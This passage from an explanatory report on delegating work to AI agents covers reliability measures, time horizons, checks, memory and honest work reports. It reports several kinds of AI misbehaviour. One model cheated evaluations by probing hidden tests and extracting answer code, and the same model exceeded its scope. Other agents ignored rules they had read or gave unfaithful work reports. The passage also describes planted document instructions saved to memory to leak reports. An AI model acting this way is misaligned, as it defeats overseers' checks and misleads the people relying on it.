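Repair also depends on noticing the error. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made tools fail 20% of the time, with faults such as timeouts and rejected logins. Most models completed nearly as many tasks as they did without the faults. But a failed login produces an error message, while exporting last year's figures by mistake does not. If half of an agent's errors are silent, and it repairs 90% of the visible ones but only 10% of the silent ones, it repairs half of them overall. Over 100 steps, its chance of success falls from 90% to 61%.

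Repeating the work doesn't necessarily expose a silent error. An agent that counts paused subscriptions as lost customers will get the same wrong total when it recalculates.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures to summarise repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If an agent has a 70% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, then over three attempts:

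pass@3 = 1 − 0.3³ = 97%

pass^3 = 0.7³ = 34%

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in consistency. Huang and colleagues compare an agent that succeeds in one of three attempts at every task with one that succeeds in all three attempts at a third of the tasks and fails every attempt at the rest. Both average 33%. The first agent has a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of zero, while the second scores 33% on both.

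The second agent would be much more useful to a manager, who could learn which tasks it handles and delegate only those. To get a good churn report from the first, the manager would need three versions and have to work out which one was right. At 20 minutes per check, that could take an hour. Pass@k is more useful when a machine can easily identify the good attempt, as automatic tests often can with code.

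In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues' test of incomplete requests, the harness with the best average was not the most consistent.

| Harness | Average success | At least once in three runs | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 22.2% | 36.1% | 9.7% |
| OpenClaw | 20.7% | 32.4% | 10.0% |
| NullClaw | 19.9% | 28.1% | 12.1% |
| NanoBot | 16.2% | 26.0% | 7.6% |

Of the tasks Codex solved at least once, it solved only 27% all three times, compared with 43% for NullClaw. The difference in pass^3 is small, and a different set of tasks might reverse it, since every run uses the same 48. These figures also show that attempts are not independent. If Codex had a 22.2% chance on every task, it would succeed at least once on 53% of tasks and every time on only 1%.

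The absolute figures are low partly because every system scored zero when constraints were missing. These zeros lower each column by a sixth but don't change the ratio between the columns, so they can't explain why most of Codex's successes were intermittent.

### Reliability as a separate measure

Developers usually report accuracy, the average share of tasks an agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton borrowed other measures from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks, with five runs per task. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and reasoning, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

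Consistency is how similar an agent's attempts are when nothing else changes. For outcomes, the score is the average across tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts scores 1, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The researchers also compared the agent's actions and the resources it used.

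Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The changes included tool faults, new data formats and reworded requests.

Predictability combines calibration with discrimination, the tendency to give successes higher confidence than failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a manager decide which reports to check.

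Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, but outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Newer models also broke fewer rules, which the researchers scored separately so that a good average wouldn't hide rare, severe failures.

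Many models coped well with broken tools but were still sensitive to wording. A manager might therefore get a good report after asking for "the churn report" and a bad one after asking for "the churn numbers, written up."

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Some of that variety is harmless even though it lowers the consistency score, since a manager doesn't mind if two correct reports involved different steps. But outcome consistency, which doesn't depend on the steps taken, was low too.

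An agent can succeed at most tasks and still be hard to depend on. If it had a 90% chance of success on every task, its outcome consistency would be only 0.64. At 99%, the score would be 0.96, so the objection that good enough models will be reliable without separate work on reliability must be true as success rates approach 100%. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and its newest models are behind those of late 2026. Its results are better evidence that accuracy and reliability can diverge than of how reliable current models are.

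### Time horizons

METR measures how agents' success rates change with the length of a task. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. Both describe how long a person would take, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

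GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). If errors arriving at a constant rate were the only cause of failure, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The shorter actual horizon suggests that some short tasks were hard for reasons other than their length.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, includes longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, so a manager who delegates a task of that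 length should expect an even chance of failure.

The 80% horizon is more useful for deciding what to hand over without review, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out. For real work, it appears to be much shorter than METR's chart suggests. The technology writer and investor Ramez Naam estimated it from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Faisal gives Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, which would be about 9 and 6 hours.

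Without human help, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which takes its data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run trained models. An organisation therefore needs a record of how agents perform on each kind of work, because an overall average would understate their success at some kinds and greatly overstate it at others.

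Naam's comparison is rough because its extrapolation relies on a general index of model ability instead of measured horizons, and because some of the tasks that staff assign may be impossible. But METR gives good reasons to expect a gap in the same direction. Its original tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are self-contained, and have clear criteria that a program can check. Performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. The people METR timed also lacked an experienced employee's background, so they probably took longer than such an employee would.

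Agents do worse when the work requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to designing a useful evaluation, with a rating of "borderline above the bar," while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. In the churn report, a program can check the totals, but someone has to judge whether a rise in churn deserves the board's attention.

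The horizon estimates are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that systematic errors in the human task times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though doubling times changed by less than 10%. The longer tasks in the November update rely mostly on estimates of how long people would take.

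Equal multiples of a time horizon don't represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it tenfold again to 5 hours.

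### Plans and checks

A harness can make long work more reliable without a better model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on building agents and found that controlled evaluations are common but evidence from sustained operation is more limited. The evidence for some widely used mechanisms is therefore indirect.

A plan divides the work into stages, each with a checkable result. Ge and colleagues describe guidance from Anthropic that recommends using a fixed sequence when the subtasks are known in advance and letting the agent choose its next step when that step depends on earlier findings. Most of the churn report suits a fixed sequence, but explaining an unexpected rise in churn doesn't.

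Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action across attempts but performed them in different orders. They see this as a reason to work on more stable planning. Order can matter. If an agent calculates churn before it removes duplicate customers, the result will be wrong even if it does both steps correctly. The study didn't test whether a written plan reduces the variation.

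Each stage should end with a check against something the agent didn't produce. For the churn report, customers at the start of the quarter, plus new customers, minus lost customers, should equal customers at the end. The agent can also compare its revenue total with the finance department's. Either comparison could expose an error that a second calculation from the same data would repeat.

Asking an agent to check its work can also help. In the case Todorova describes, Claude's first list of customer issues contained at most 71% of them, and Claude found more only when told to check. This is one example, but it suggests that the harness should automatically prompt the agent to check its work, since a delegator may not think to ask.

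An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for a test. On GAIA, confidence scores often failed to separate good answers from bad ones, so an agent that relied on them could skip checking a report that needed it.

Tests can also be unreliable if the agent can interfere with them. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts. A harness should run the tests itself and keep them where the agent can't read or change them.

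When a check fails, someone has to find out why. Ge and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent delegates searches to other agents and combines their findings. Users reported that it missed easy-to-find information, but the developers couldn't tell whether the cause was bad queries, poor choice of sources or broken tools. They could locate and fix the failures only after adding tracing, a record of what the agents did at each step.

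### Restarting without losing the work

A checkpoint is a saved state from which the agent can resume. Suppose a final check catches every error in the 100-step report, and the agent starts again from the beginning whenever the check fails. With a 37% chance of success each time, it needs 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps. If it instead checks and saves its work every ten steps, each group of ten has a 90% chance of success. The agent repeats only the groups that fail and finishes in about 111 steps on average.

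The calculation assumes perfect checks and independent errors. Errors aren't independent if, for example, the agent lacks access to a table it needs, because restarting will repeat the failure. After two failures at the same stage, the agent should try a different approach or ask for help. It also needs a limit on its attempts, and it must stay within its scope, which GPT-5.6 Sol often failed to do in OpenAI's tests.

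A checkpoint can restore files but can't undo actions in the outside world. If the agent emails the sales team, crashes and resumes from an earlier point, it may send the same email again. The harness should record external actions separately so the agent can see what it has already done.

Long runs can also outlast the software version they started on. Anthropic's developers found that an update to Claude Research could reach agents halfway through their work. They kept the old and new versions running together and moved traffic across gradually, so active runs could continue. This is practical evidence that saved work must stay compatible with the system that resumes it, although Ge and colleagues don't report how many runs the method saved.

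### Notes and changes of plan

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Long work can fill it with instructions, tool results and drafts. The harness then has to remove or shorten some of the older text and may lose an important detail, such as the rule against naming customers.

Notes in a separate file can preserve these details. For the churn report, they should contain the manager's original message word for word, the scope, any decisions and their reasons, the stages completed, and any open questions. The agent should reread them after the harness shortens its context and before it delivers the report. These notes serve one task, unlike memory that carries over to later ones. Like the list of default constraints, they should be short.

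Notes can also preserve a mistake. If the agent guesses that the billing system is the correct source and writes "the billing system is the correct source", it may later treat the guess as a fact, so each entry should state where the information came from.

Huang and colleagues recommend that harnesses keep requirements available when they assemble a model's context. Their results suggest that developers should test this with each model they support. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success by 8.6 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. The harnesses differ in many ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of notes.

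Notes are especially useful when the manager changes the request. Suppose the agent has finished the charts when the manager writes, "Leave out the Nordic business, we sold it." The agent could treat this message as the whole request and forget the format or the rule on names. It could also delete the Nordic chart but leave the Nordic customers in the totals.

To avoid both errors, the agent should update the request in its notes, mark what changed, and find every result that depends on those changes. Here, it would need to recalculate the totals and redraw the charts, but it could keep the slide layout and exported data. It should then repeat the checks, because numbers that matched before the change may no longer match. If the new message conflicts with an earlier instruction and the manager's intention is unclear, the agent should ask before redoing the work.

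The closest measurement comes from Gulati and colleagues' experiment, in which late answers helped more in code repair than in short tasks with many tools. The researchers supplied a missing fact, but a change of plan replaces a fact the agent has already used. Replacing a fact is probably harder to handle, because the old one remains in the agent's drafts and calculations.

### Setting a target from the cost of failure

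How reliable an agent needs to be depends on what happens when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant if someone reviews its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a far stricter standard than a churn report needs.

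For ordinary work, a manager can compare the time a check takes with the damage it prevents. If the check catches every error, it is reasonable to skip it when

reliability > 1 − check time ÷ (cost of an error that gets through − cost of fixing it beforehand).

The check in the earlier example took 20 minutes, and fixing a bad report took 90. If an error that reached the board took 15 hours of somebody's time, the agent would need to be about 97.5% reliable before the manager could save time by skipping the check. This threshold changes with the times involved. The last column below gives the number of successes in a row that would be convincing evidence that an agent is above the threshold, because an agent exactly at the threshold would achieve that run less than 5% of the time.

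| Use of the report | Cost of an error that gets through | Reliability needed to skip the check | Successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's own planning | 4 hours | 87% | 21 |
| Board meeting | 15 hours | 97.5% | 120 |
| Statement to investors | 40 hours | 99.1% | 345 |

To meet a 97.5% target over 100 steps, an agent that makes an error at 1% of steps would have to repair about 39 of every 40 errors. The 80% horizon can't show that an agent has reached this level. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

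If the check catches only half the errors, it saves half as much, and the threshold for the board report falls to about 95%. The agent itself is no better, and the manager may gain more by improving the check than by dropping it. The calculation doesn't apply to irreversible actions, which still need a person's confirmation.

A quarterly report would take 30 years to produce 120 results. A company can build a record sooner by running the agent on past quarters and similar reports whose correct figures it already knows. The company should use varied cases and run each one several times, since 120 successes on the same report would be weak evidence that the agent will get the next one right. Until the agent has such a record, the manager should keep doing the 20-minute check.

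## Remembering the workplace and learning from feedback

Suppose the manager's 20-minute check shows that the churn report counted lost customers from the wrong database. A new analyst would need to be told only once. By the third report, the analyst would also know who reads it and whom to ask about the billing data, and the manager could hand over the work in a sentence. An agent without memory would make the same mistake next quarter. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these normally stay fixed once customers are using it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) points out that an agent without memory starts from zero even on a request it handled yesterday.

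In the earlier example, the manager spent 15 minutes on each report writing the request and answering a question. Suppose 11 of those minutes go to explaining things that never change. An employee needs that explanation once, but an agent that forgets it would take up nine more hours of the manager's time over 50 similar tasks a year.

Memory is the information a harness saves from one task and supplies in later ones, unlike the notes an agent keeps for a single long task. It has to include four kinds of information.

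| What to remember | In the churn report | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the organisation | Billing records a cancellation on the day it happens | The company replaces the system |
| A person's preferences | This manager wants one chart per slide | The agent applies it to another manager |
| Procedures | Remove duplicate customers, then calculate churn | A step changes and the saved version doesn't |
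| Past corrections | Count lost customers from billing, not sales | The agent applies it to reports where it is wrong |

Many tasks need several kinds of memory at once. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that each served one simulated user over 25 sessions of daily life and work. Most of the tasks required both a personal detail and a procedure, such as the user's latest meal preference and the usual way of posting an update. When the researchers supplied the right memories, the agent succeeded in 83.9% of the sessions that used tools. With Claude Code's own memory, it succeeded in 22.4%. The agent could therefore do most of the work, and usually failed because it didn't have the right information when it needed it.

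### How a memory forms and changes

Tablan and colleagues describe a memory system made by the company they work for. When a task ends, the agent reviews the conversation and any feedback, then writes one rule in the form "when this happens, do that." The harness ignores anything the agent tries to save during the task, because the agent may be confident and wrong. Filters then reject malicious or trivial entries and merge duplicates. To make entries easier to find, each includes a question a future agent might ask, such as "Which database holds lost customers?" The agent decides when to search, with a reminder to reread a rule before any consequential step. Other processes remove old entries and resolve conflicts between the rest.

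A saved memory can still fail to help. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding et al., 2026) tested agents on 26 series of related tasks with memory switched on and off, clearing the conversation between tasks. With one harness, memory raised the average scores of seven models by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. It helped most with recalling facts and replacing outdated ones, and less with procedures.

The researchers found five common faults in the weaker runs and designed a remedy for each.

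| Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent plans before looking at its memory | Consult memory before drafting a plan |
| Old and new facts sit side by side | Store each fact with its scope, current value and expiry date |
| A successful procedure stays buried in an old conversation | Save it as a file that states when to use it |
| The agent acts without checking what it has saved | Block the answer until it has read the relevant memory |
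| The old value returns after a correction | Overwrite it when the session ends |

With all five remedies, the gain from memory on tasks involving corrected information doubled from 0.12 to 0.24. The overall gain rose only from 0.13 to 0.15, which is within the variation between runs, and results on procedures got slightly worse. The remedies are therefore promising for corrections but are not a general improvement.

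### Where to keep it

A product can keep memories in four places, and many combine several of them.

| Place | How it works | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The harness supplies the whole file with every task | The model reads all of it each time | The agent reads a rule and doesn't follow it |
| Searchable store | The agent or harness retrieves entries that match the task | Someone has to build and tune the search | The search misses an entry or returns a similar but irrelevant one |
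| Shared team memory | Several people's agents use the same store | Someone has to set access rules and settle conflicts | One person's preference or secret reaches everyone |
| Updated weights | Further training changes the model itself | Training, then new safety tests | New training overwrites old behaviour |

An instruction file is the simplest way to store memories and suits a short list of rules. According to *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat and Desmond, 2026), as the file grows, it takes more computing to read, can exceed the context window, and may make the model perform worse. The paper's alternative links related memories and retrieves only those a task needs, so the amount the model reads doesn't grow as memories accumulate.

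But a search can return the wrong memory. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) describes an agent that had to audit the statistics in a research paper. The agent retrieved a successful earlier case about the same paper, but that case involved matching the paper's methods to its code. It then skipped some of the arithmetic it was supposed to check and scored 0.333. Similarly, a search for "churn" could easily return notes about the sales team's forecast.

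Shared memory lets one person's correction help the whole team, and the correction can remain useful after the model that recorded it is replaced. Tablan and colleagues had Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each use rules the other had written. Compared with no memory, success rose by 22 percentage points for Mistral Large and 7 for Sonnet 5. A company that stores its corrections outside the model can therefore change models without losing all of them.

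### Working in a company with a history

An agent would need less memory if it could look everything up. Two tests from autumn 2026 place agents in companies that already have documents, permissions and a history.

*WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from a real company's records before adding any tasks. The agent takes the place of a particular employee on a particular date and sees only what that employee could have seen, usually hundreds of files. Two industry experts wrote eight tasks based on real events, such as auditing a change of supplier. For comparison, each expert also chose a small set of files for every task, with a median of nine files.

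| | Everything the employee could see | Files chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read the evidence it needed | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria met when it had read the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

With the full set of files, agents mainly had trouble finding the evidence. Once they had found it, the extra files did little harm. Agents failed to meet a criterion 275 times, and in 175 of those cases they had never read the evidence. Claude Opus 5 did best, meeting 79.5% of criteria with the full files. On one task, agents did better with the full files, possibly because the experts had left out related records that explained the evidence. The study covers only one company and eight tasks, and the 95% interval for the difference in criteria met runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points.

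These results suggest that an agent should remember where it found things. A note of where finance keeps its reconciled totals will stay useful longer than a copy of last quarter's totals.

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying et al., 2026) simulated entire organisations. AI models played professionals who exchanged messages, held meetings, delegated work and reviewed the results. Their files and decisions shaped later assignments. One simulated finance firm grew from 27 files to 497 in six simulated months. The researchers took 406 tasks from 23 organisations, and 71 experts gave feedback on the tasks and scoring criteria. An agent passes a task only if it meets every required criterion.

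| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with a critical requirement missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.4% | 20.8% |
| Grok-4.7 | 58.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.7% | 41.4% |

Missing a critical requirement makes the work essentially unusable, so most of the failures were serious. Average scores can hide these failures. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged a higher score than Claude Opus 5.5 for requirements met (76.1 against 67.5) but passed fewer tasks (39.4% against 50.7%).

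Every attempt in both tests starts from a fixed copy of the company, and the agent keeps nothing from earlier attempts. The scores therefore measure how the agent performs as a capable newcomer on its first day, with good access to files but no experience of the company. They don't measure how much it would improve with six months of feedback.

### Whether a correction holds

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. From about two months of one programmer's daily use of a coding agent, they collected 142 cases in which the agent had gone against the programmer's correction. They used these cases to build 19 new tasks with 29 checks. Each task required something the programmer had already asked for, such as cleaning up temporary files, but didn't mention it.

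| What the agent had | Preferences followed, average of six models |
|---|---|
| No record of the corrections | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a searchable memory | 42.5% |
| Relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All rules as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with their scope and explicit checks | 70.1% |

Agents broke nearly half the rules even when they were given all of them. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it. The test covers one person's preferences, so the exact figures may not apply to other people, but the gap between having a rule and following it is large. BARC-Bench found the same weakness when agents read a restriction and then acted against it.

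The researchers' system, also called TellOnce, turns corrections into rules with checks. It decides whether a message expresses a lasting requirement, records where the requirement applies, and compares it with existing rules. If it can write a reliable check, the harness runs that check on the agent's later work and sends back any violations. In one test, simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase and then stopped. GPT-5.6 Sol then broke at least one preference in 39.2% of rounds with TellOnce, 93.0% with Mem0 and 100% with no memory. When it received the relevant rules as text, without checks, the rate was 55.5%. The checks clearly helped, but users would still have had to repeat themselves often.

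Corrections can also help an agent complete more tasks. Tablan and colleagues found that corrections raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on a bank's customer service tasks from 24.8% to 39.7%. However, the agent repeated the same 97 tasks four times, and each correction contained the right actions for that exact task. The agent could therefore succeed by remembering the answers, which is easier than applying a lesson to a new case.

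*After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) tested whether feedback on one task helps agents with a related task. An agent failed a task and then received feedback until its work was acceptable. Zhang and Lin then gave the full record, including the failure and the feedback, to an agent with a related task. In insurance and consulting workflows, agents with the full record succeeded on 67 of 100 tasks, compared with 42 for agents that started fresh and 23 for agents given only the record of the failure. In banking, law and consulting projects, the full record made no clear difference (45 with it and 47 when starting fresh, in one version of the test).

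The workflow lessons were often about procedure, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards, and applied even when the right decision was different. In the professional projects, a correction could suit only one job. In one case, an earlier user had approved valuing future income as if it arrived at the end of each year. The new request explicitly asked for the mid-year method. The agent calculated both but reported the end-of-year result, while agents without the corrected record got it right.

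### The churn correction, step by step

Suppose that in April the manager comments on the draft churn report: "Take lost customers from billing. Sales only marks them as lost when a rep closes the account." The agent should fix the draft and then save a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Count lost customers from billing, not the sales database |
| Applies to | The quarterly churn report for the board |
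| Doesn't apply to | Reports on sales activity, or requests that name another source |
| Reason | Sales records a loss only when a rep closes the account |
| Who said it | The manager, in a comment on the April draft |
| Replaces | "Lost customers: sales database," saved in January |
| Check | The exported list of lost customers comes from billing |
| Review | When the company changes its billing system |

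The agent first has to decide whether the correction is permanent. "Take lost customers from billing" could have been a one-day workaround while the sales database was down, but the manager gave a reason that will still apply in July. If the manager hadn't given a reason, the agent should have asked, "Should I use billing for every board churn report?"

The agent then has to find everything that still uses the old source, including January's note, the saved procedure, and any spreadsheet template that draws on the sales database. If it misses the template, the error could return in July even though the note has been corrected.

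In July, the manager writes only "Get the churn report ready." The harness should supply the record before the agent exports any data and run the check before the agent delivers the report.

The same record should keep the agent from applying the rule too broadly. If the sales director asks which accounts the reps closed last month, the sales database is the right source. For a report the record doesn't mention, such as lost revenue by region, billing is probably better, given the reason for the rule. The agent can use billing there but should say so, because the manager never extended the rule to that report. If the manager asks in October for churn "as sales sees it," the agent should follow the new request for that report and return to the rule for the next one.

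### Stale notes, leaks and planted instructions

An agent could also have saved "Billing is the company's source for customer data," which is much broader than what the manager said. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* that agents often overstate claims this way. In their test, a user made a questionable claim in one chat, and the agent then answered neutral questions in a new one. In 38.8% of runs, the saved state gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it omitted the source. The agent relied on the claim in its later answers in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't.

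Agents may be more likely to save claims they already accept, which could explain part of that difference. But when the researchers strongly instructed one model not to save the claim, its saving rate fell from 22.8% to 14.2% and its later failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%. This suggests the notes cause much of the harm. Newer models relied on such claims far less often, but saving one still more than doubled their failure rate.

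Taking the claim back in conversation helped less than asking the agent to edit or delete its note. Even after two such requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. A product should therefore let people see and delete memories themselves, and confirm the deletion by checking the memory store rather than the agent's reply.

Notes can also become outdated without anyone making a mistake. Each note needs a source, a date and a condition that triggers a review, and the agent should check an old note against the original record before relying on it for a consequential step. Maintaining the notes gets harder as the history grows. In Qin and colleagues' test, the share of failures that involved the links between memories rose from 59.8% in early sessions to 72.9% in late ones.

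Shared memory can reveal information to people who shouldn't have it. Suppose the agent learns in a private finance channel that the company is selling its Nordic business and saves the note "Leave out the Nordic customers." If it follows that note in a report for another department, it may disclose the sale. A note should have the same access restrictions as its source, and the harness should apply them before the model sees the note. OfficeTown works this way for documents. Role, ownership, sharing rules and confidentiality determine what each person's agent can see, and managers don't automatically get access to their staff's files.

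Memory also makes planted instructions more dangerous. A document might contain hidden instructions to copy every report to an outside address, and an agent that saves them to memory may leak every later report instead of just one. TellOnce reduces this risk by basing lasting rules on the user's own words, and Tablan and colleagues' system filters entries before saving them. Some planted text may still get through, so the harness should take permissions only from the scope of the task, never from a saved note.

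### Whether notes are enough

Researchers call this kind of improvement continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it for agents as using experience and feedback to update what the harness saves, the model's weights, or both. Researchers disagree about whether saved notes are enough without updating the weights.

Tablan and colleagues argue that they can, although they sell such a system. The best direct comparison comes from Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave a small model 109 tasks in four settings, such as fixing problems in one code repository, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. Without learning, it succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. Keeping past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, a larger gain than updating its weights alone. Doing both raised it to 51.6%.

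The extra 2.2 points understate the effect of the weight updates. With past attempts in its context, the model looked fewer things up but often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work. Training helped restore both habits. However, it needed 16 automatically graded attempts at a task in each round, whereas a manager gives one correction in one sentence. A larger model might use its notes more carefully without this training.

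The argument for changing a model's weights is stronger when a lesson is hard to put into words, because a note can only contain what someone has managed to express. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-AI Interaction* (2026) points out that professionals' standards are often poorly documented and differ from the average that a model learns. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods and found that reinforcement learning during use adapted best to changed knowledge, though it was sensitive to noisy rewards. The paper concludes that only some kinds of change call for new weights.

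However, a model's weights are a poor place to store a company's facts. According to *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model can easily recite a fact newly trained into its weights but has more trouble using it. Later training can also overwrite earlier behaviour. It would also be hard to show a fact in the weights to one department and hide it from another, or to delete a fact that becomes outdated when, for example, the billing system changes.

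Qin and colleagues combined the two approaches by training a model to maintain notes. With users it had not trained on, the resulting agent succeeded in 40.8% of all sessions, about twice the rate with Claude Code's own memory. This division between training and notes seems the most sensible for now. A developer can train the general skill of keeping and applying notes once for all customers, while each company's facts and corrections stay in notes that people can read, restrict and delete.

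### Giving a correction only once

People should have to give a correction only once, which requires a product to follow corrections very reliably. In the best condition of the programmer test, corrections held 70% of the time. If that were the rate for each quarter, and quarters were independent, a correction would have only a 24% chance of holding all year. For a 90% chance, it would have to hold about 97.4% of the time each quarter.

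Testers should correct the agent's report in ordinary words, end the session, and then assign several new tasks without a reminder. The tasks should include the same report, a similar report where the correction would be wrong, a request that overrides the correction, and a report assigned after a later correction has replaced the first. Testers should count missed corrections separately from corrections applied where they don't belong, because an agent that applied every correction everywhere would never miss one.

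If the agent can't save a correction or can't tell how widely it applies, it should say so immediately, because a manager who believes the agent has learned the lesson will probably stop checking for that mistake.

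## Reporting work so that a person can check it

Even an agent that remembers every correction will sometimes get the churn report wrong, and the manager has to spot the error in what it hands back. Suppose it hands back nine slides and the word "Done." To confirm the churn rate, the manager has to find out which database the agent used, export the customers again, remove the duplicates and recalculate, which is most of the work the manager wanted to delegate.

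In the earlier example, the manager took two hours to do the report alone. Briefing the agent, answering its question and repairing its work took 42 minutes on average, which leaves 78 minutes for checking. If checking takes longer than that, the manager would save time by doing the report alone. A faster agent may make the problem worse by producing more reports to check.

### What a report should contain

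*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues) says that when an agent finishes, it needs to tell people whether it achieved the goal and whether it changed anything else along the way. It also has to choose a suitable level of detail and help people verify its work. For delegated work, a useful report covers what the agent did, what it didn't do, what it assumed, the evidence for each claim, and where it is unsure.

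A poor report on the churn task might read:

> The Q3 churn deck is done. I used the latest customer data, checked that all the figures reconcile, and removed every customer name. It's ready for the board.

All of this could be true, but the manager can't confirm any of it without opening the data. "The latest customer data" could mean billing or sales, and "reconcile" doesn't say with what. A good report on the same slides might read:

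| Part | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Done | Q3 churn was 3.5% (294 of 8,400 customers). The draft is in your folder, and I have sent it to nobody. |
| Not done | I haven't explained the rise in September. That needs support records, which I can't open. |
| Assumed | I counted 38 paused subscriptions as active. Counting them as lost would make churn 4.0%. |
| Evidence | 8,400 customers at the start + 610 new − 294 lost = 8,716, the same as on billing's own dashboard (link). A search of the slides for all 9,010 customer names found none (search log). |
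| Unsure | My revenue total is 0.3% above finance's, and I don't know why. |

The manager can now open the dashboard, compare one number, decide how to treat paused subscriptions and ask finance about the revenue, perhaps in 5 minutes instead of 20. The assumption is especially useful because the agent worked out how much it affects churn. If churn had stayed at 3.5% either way, the agent could have left the assumption out.

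The report is also short. A log of all 100 steps would contain more evidence, but few managers would read it. The agent should link to the log and include in the report only what the manager needs to make a decision.

### How often reports are wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between programmers and agents. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the session's records contradicted it or didn't support it, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of the reports, and several in most of those.

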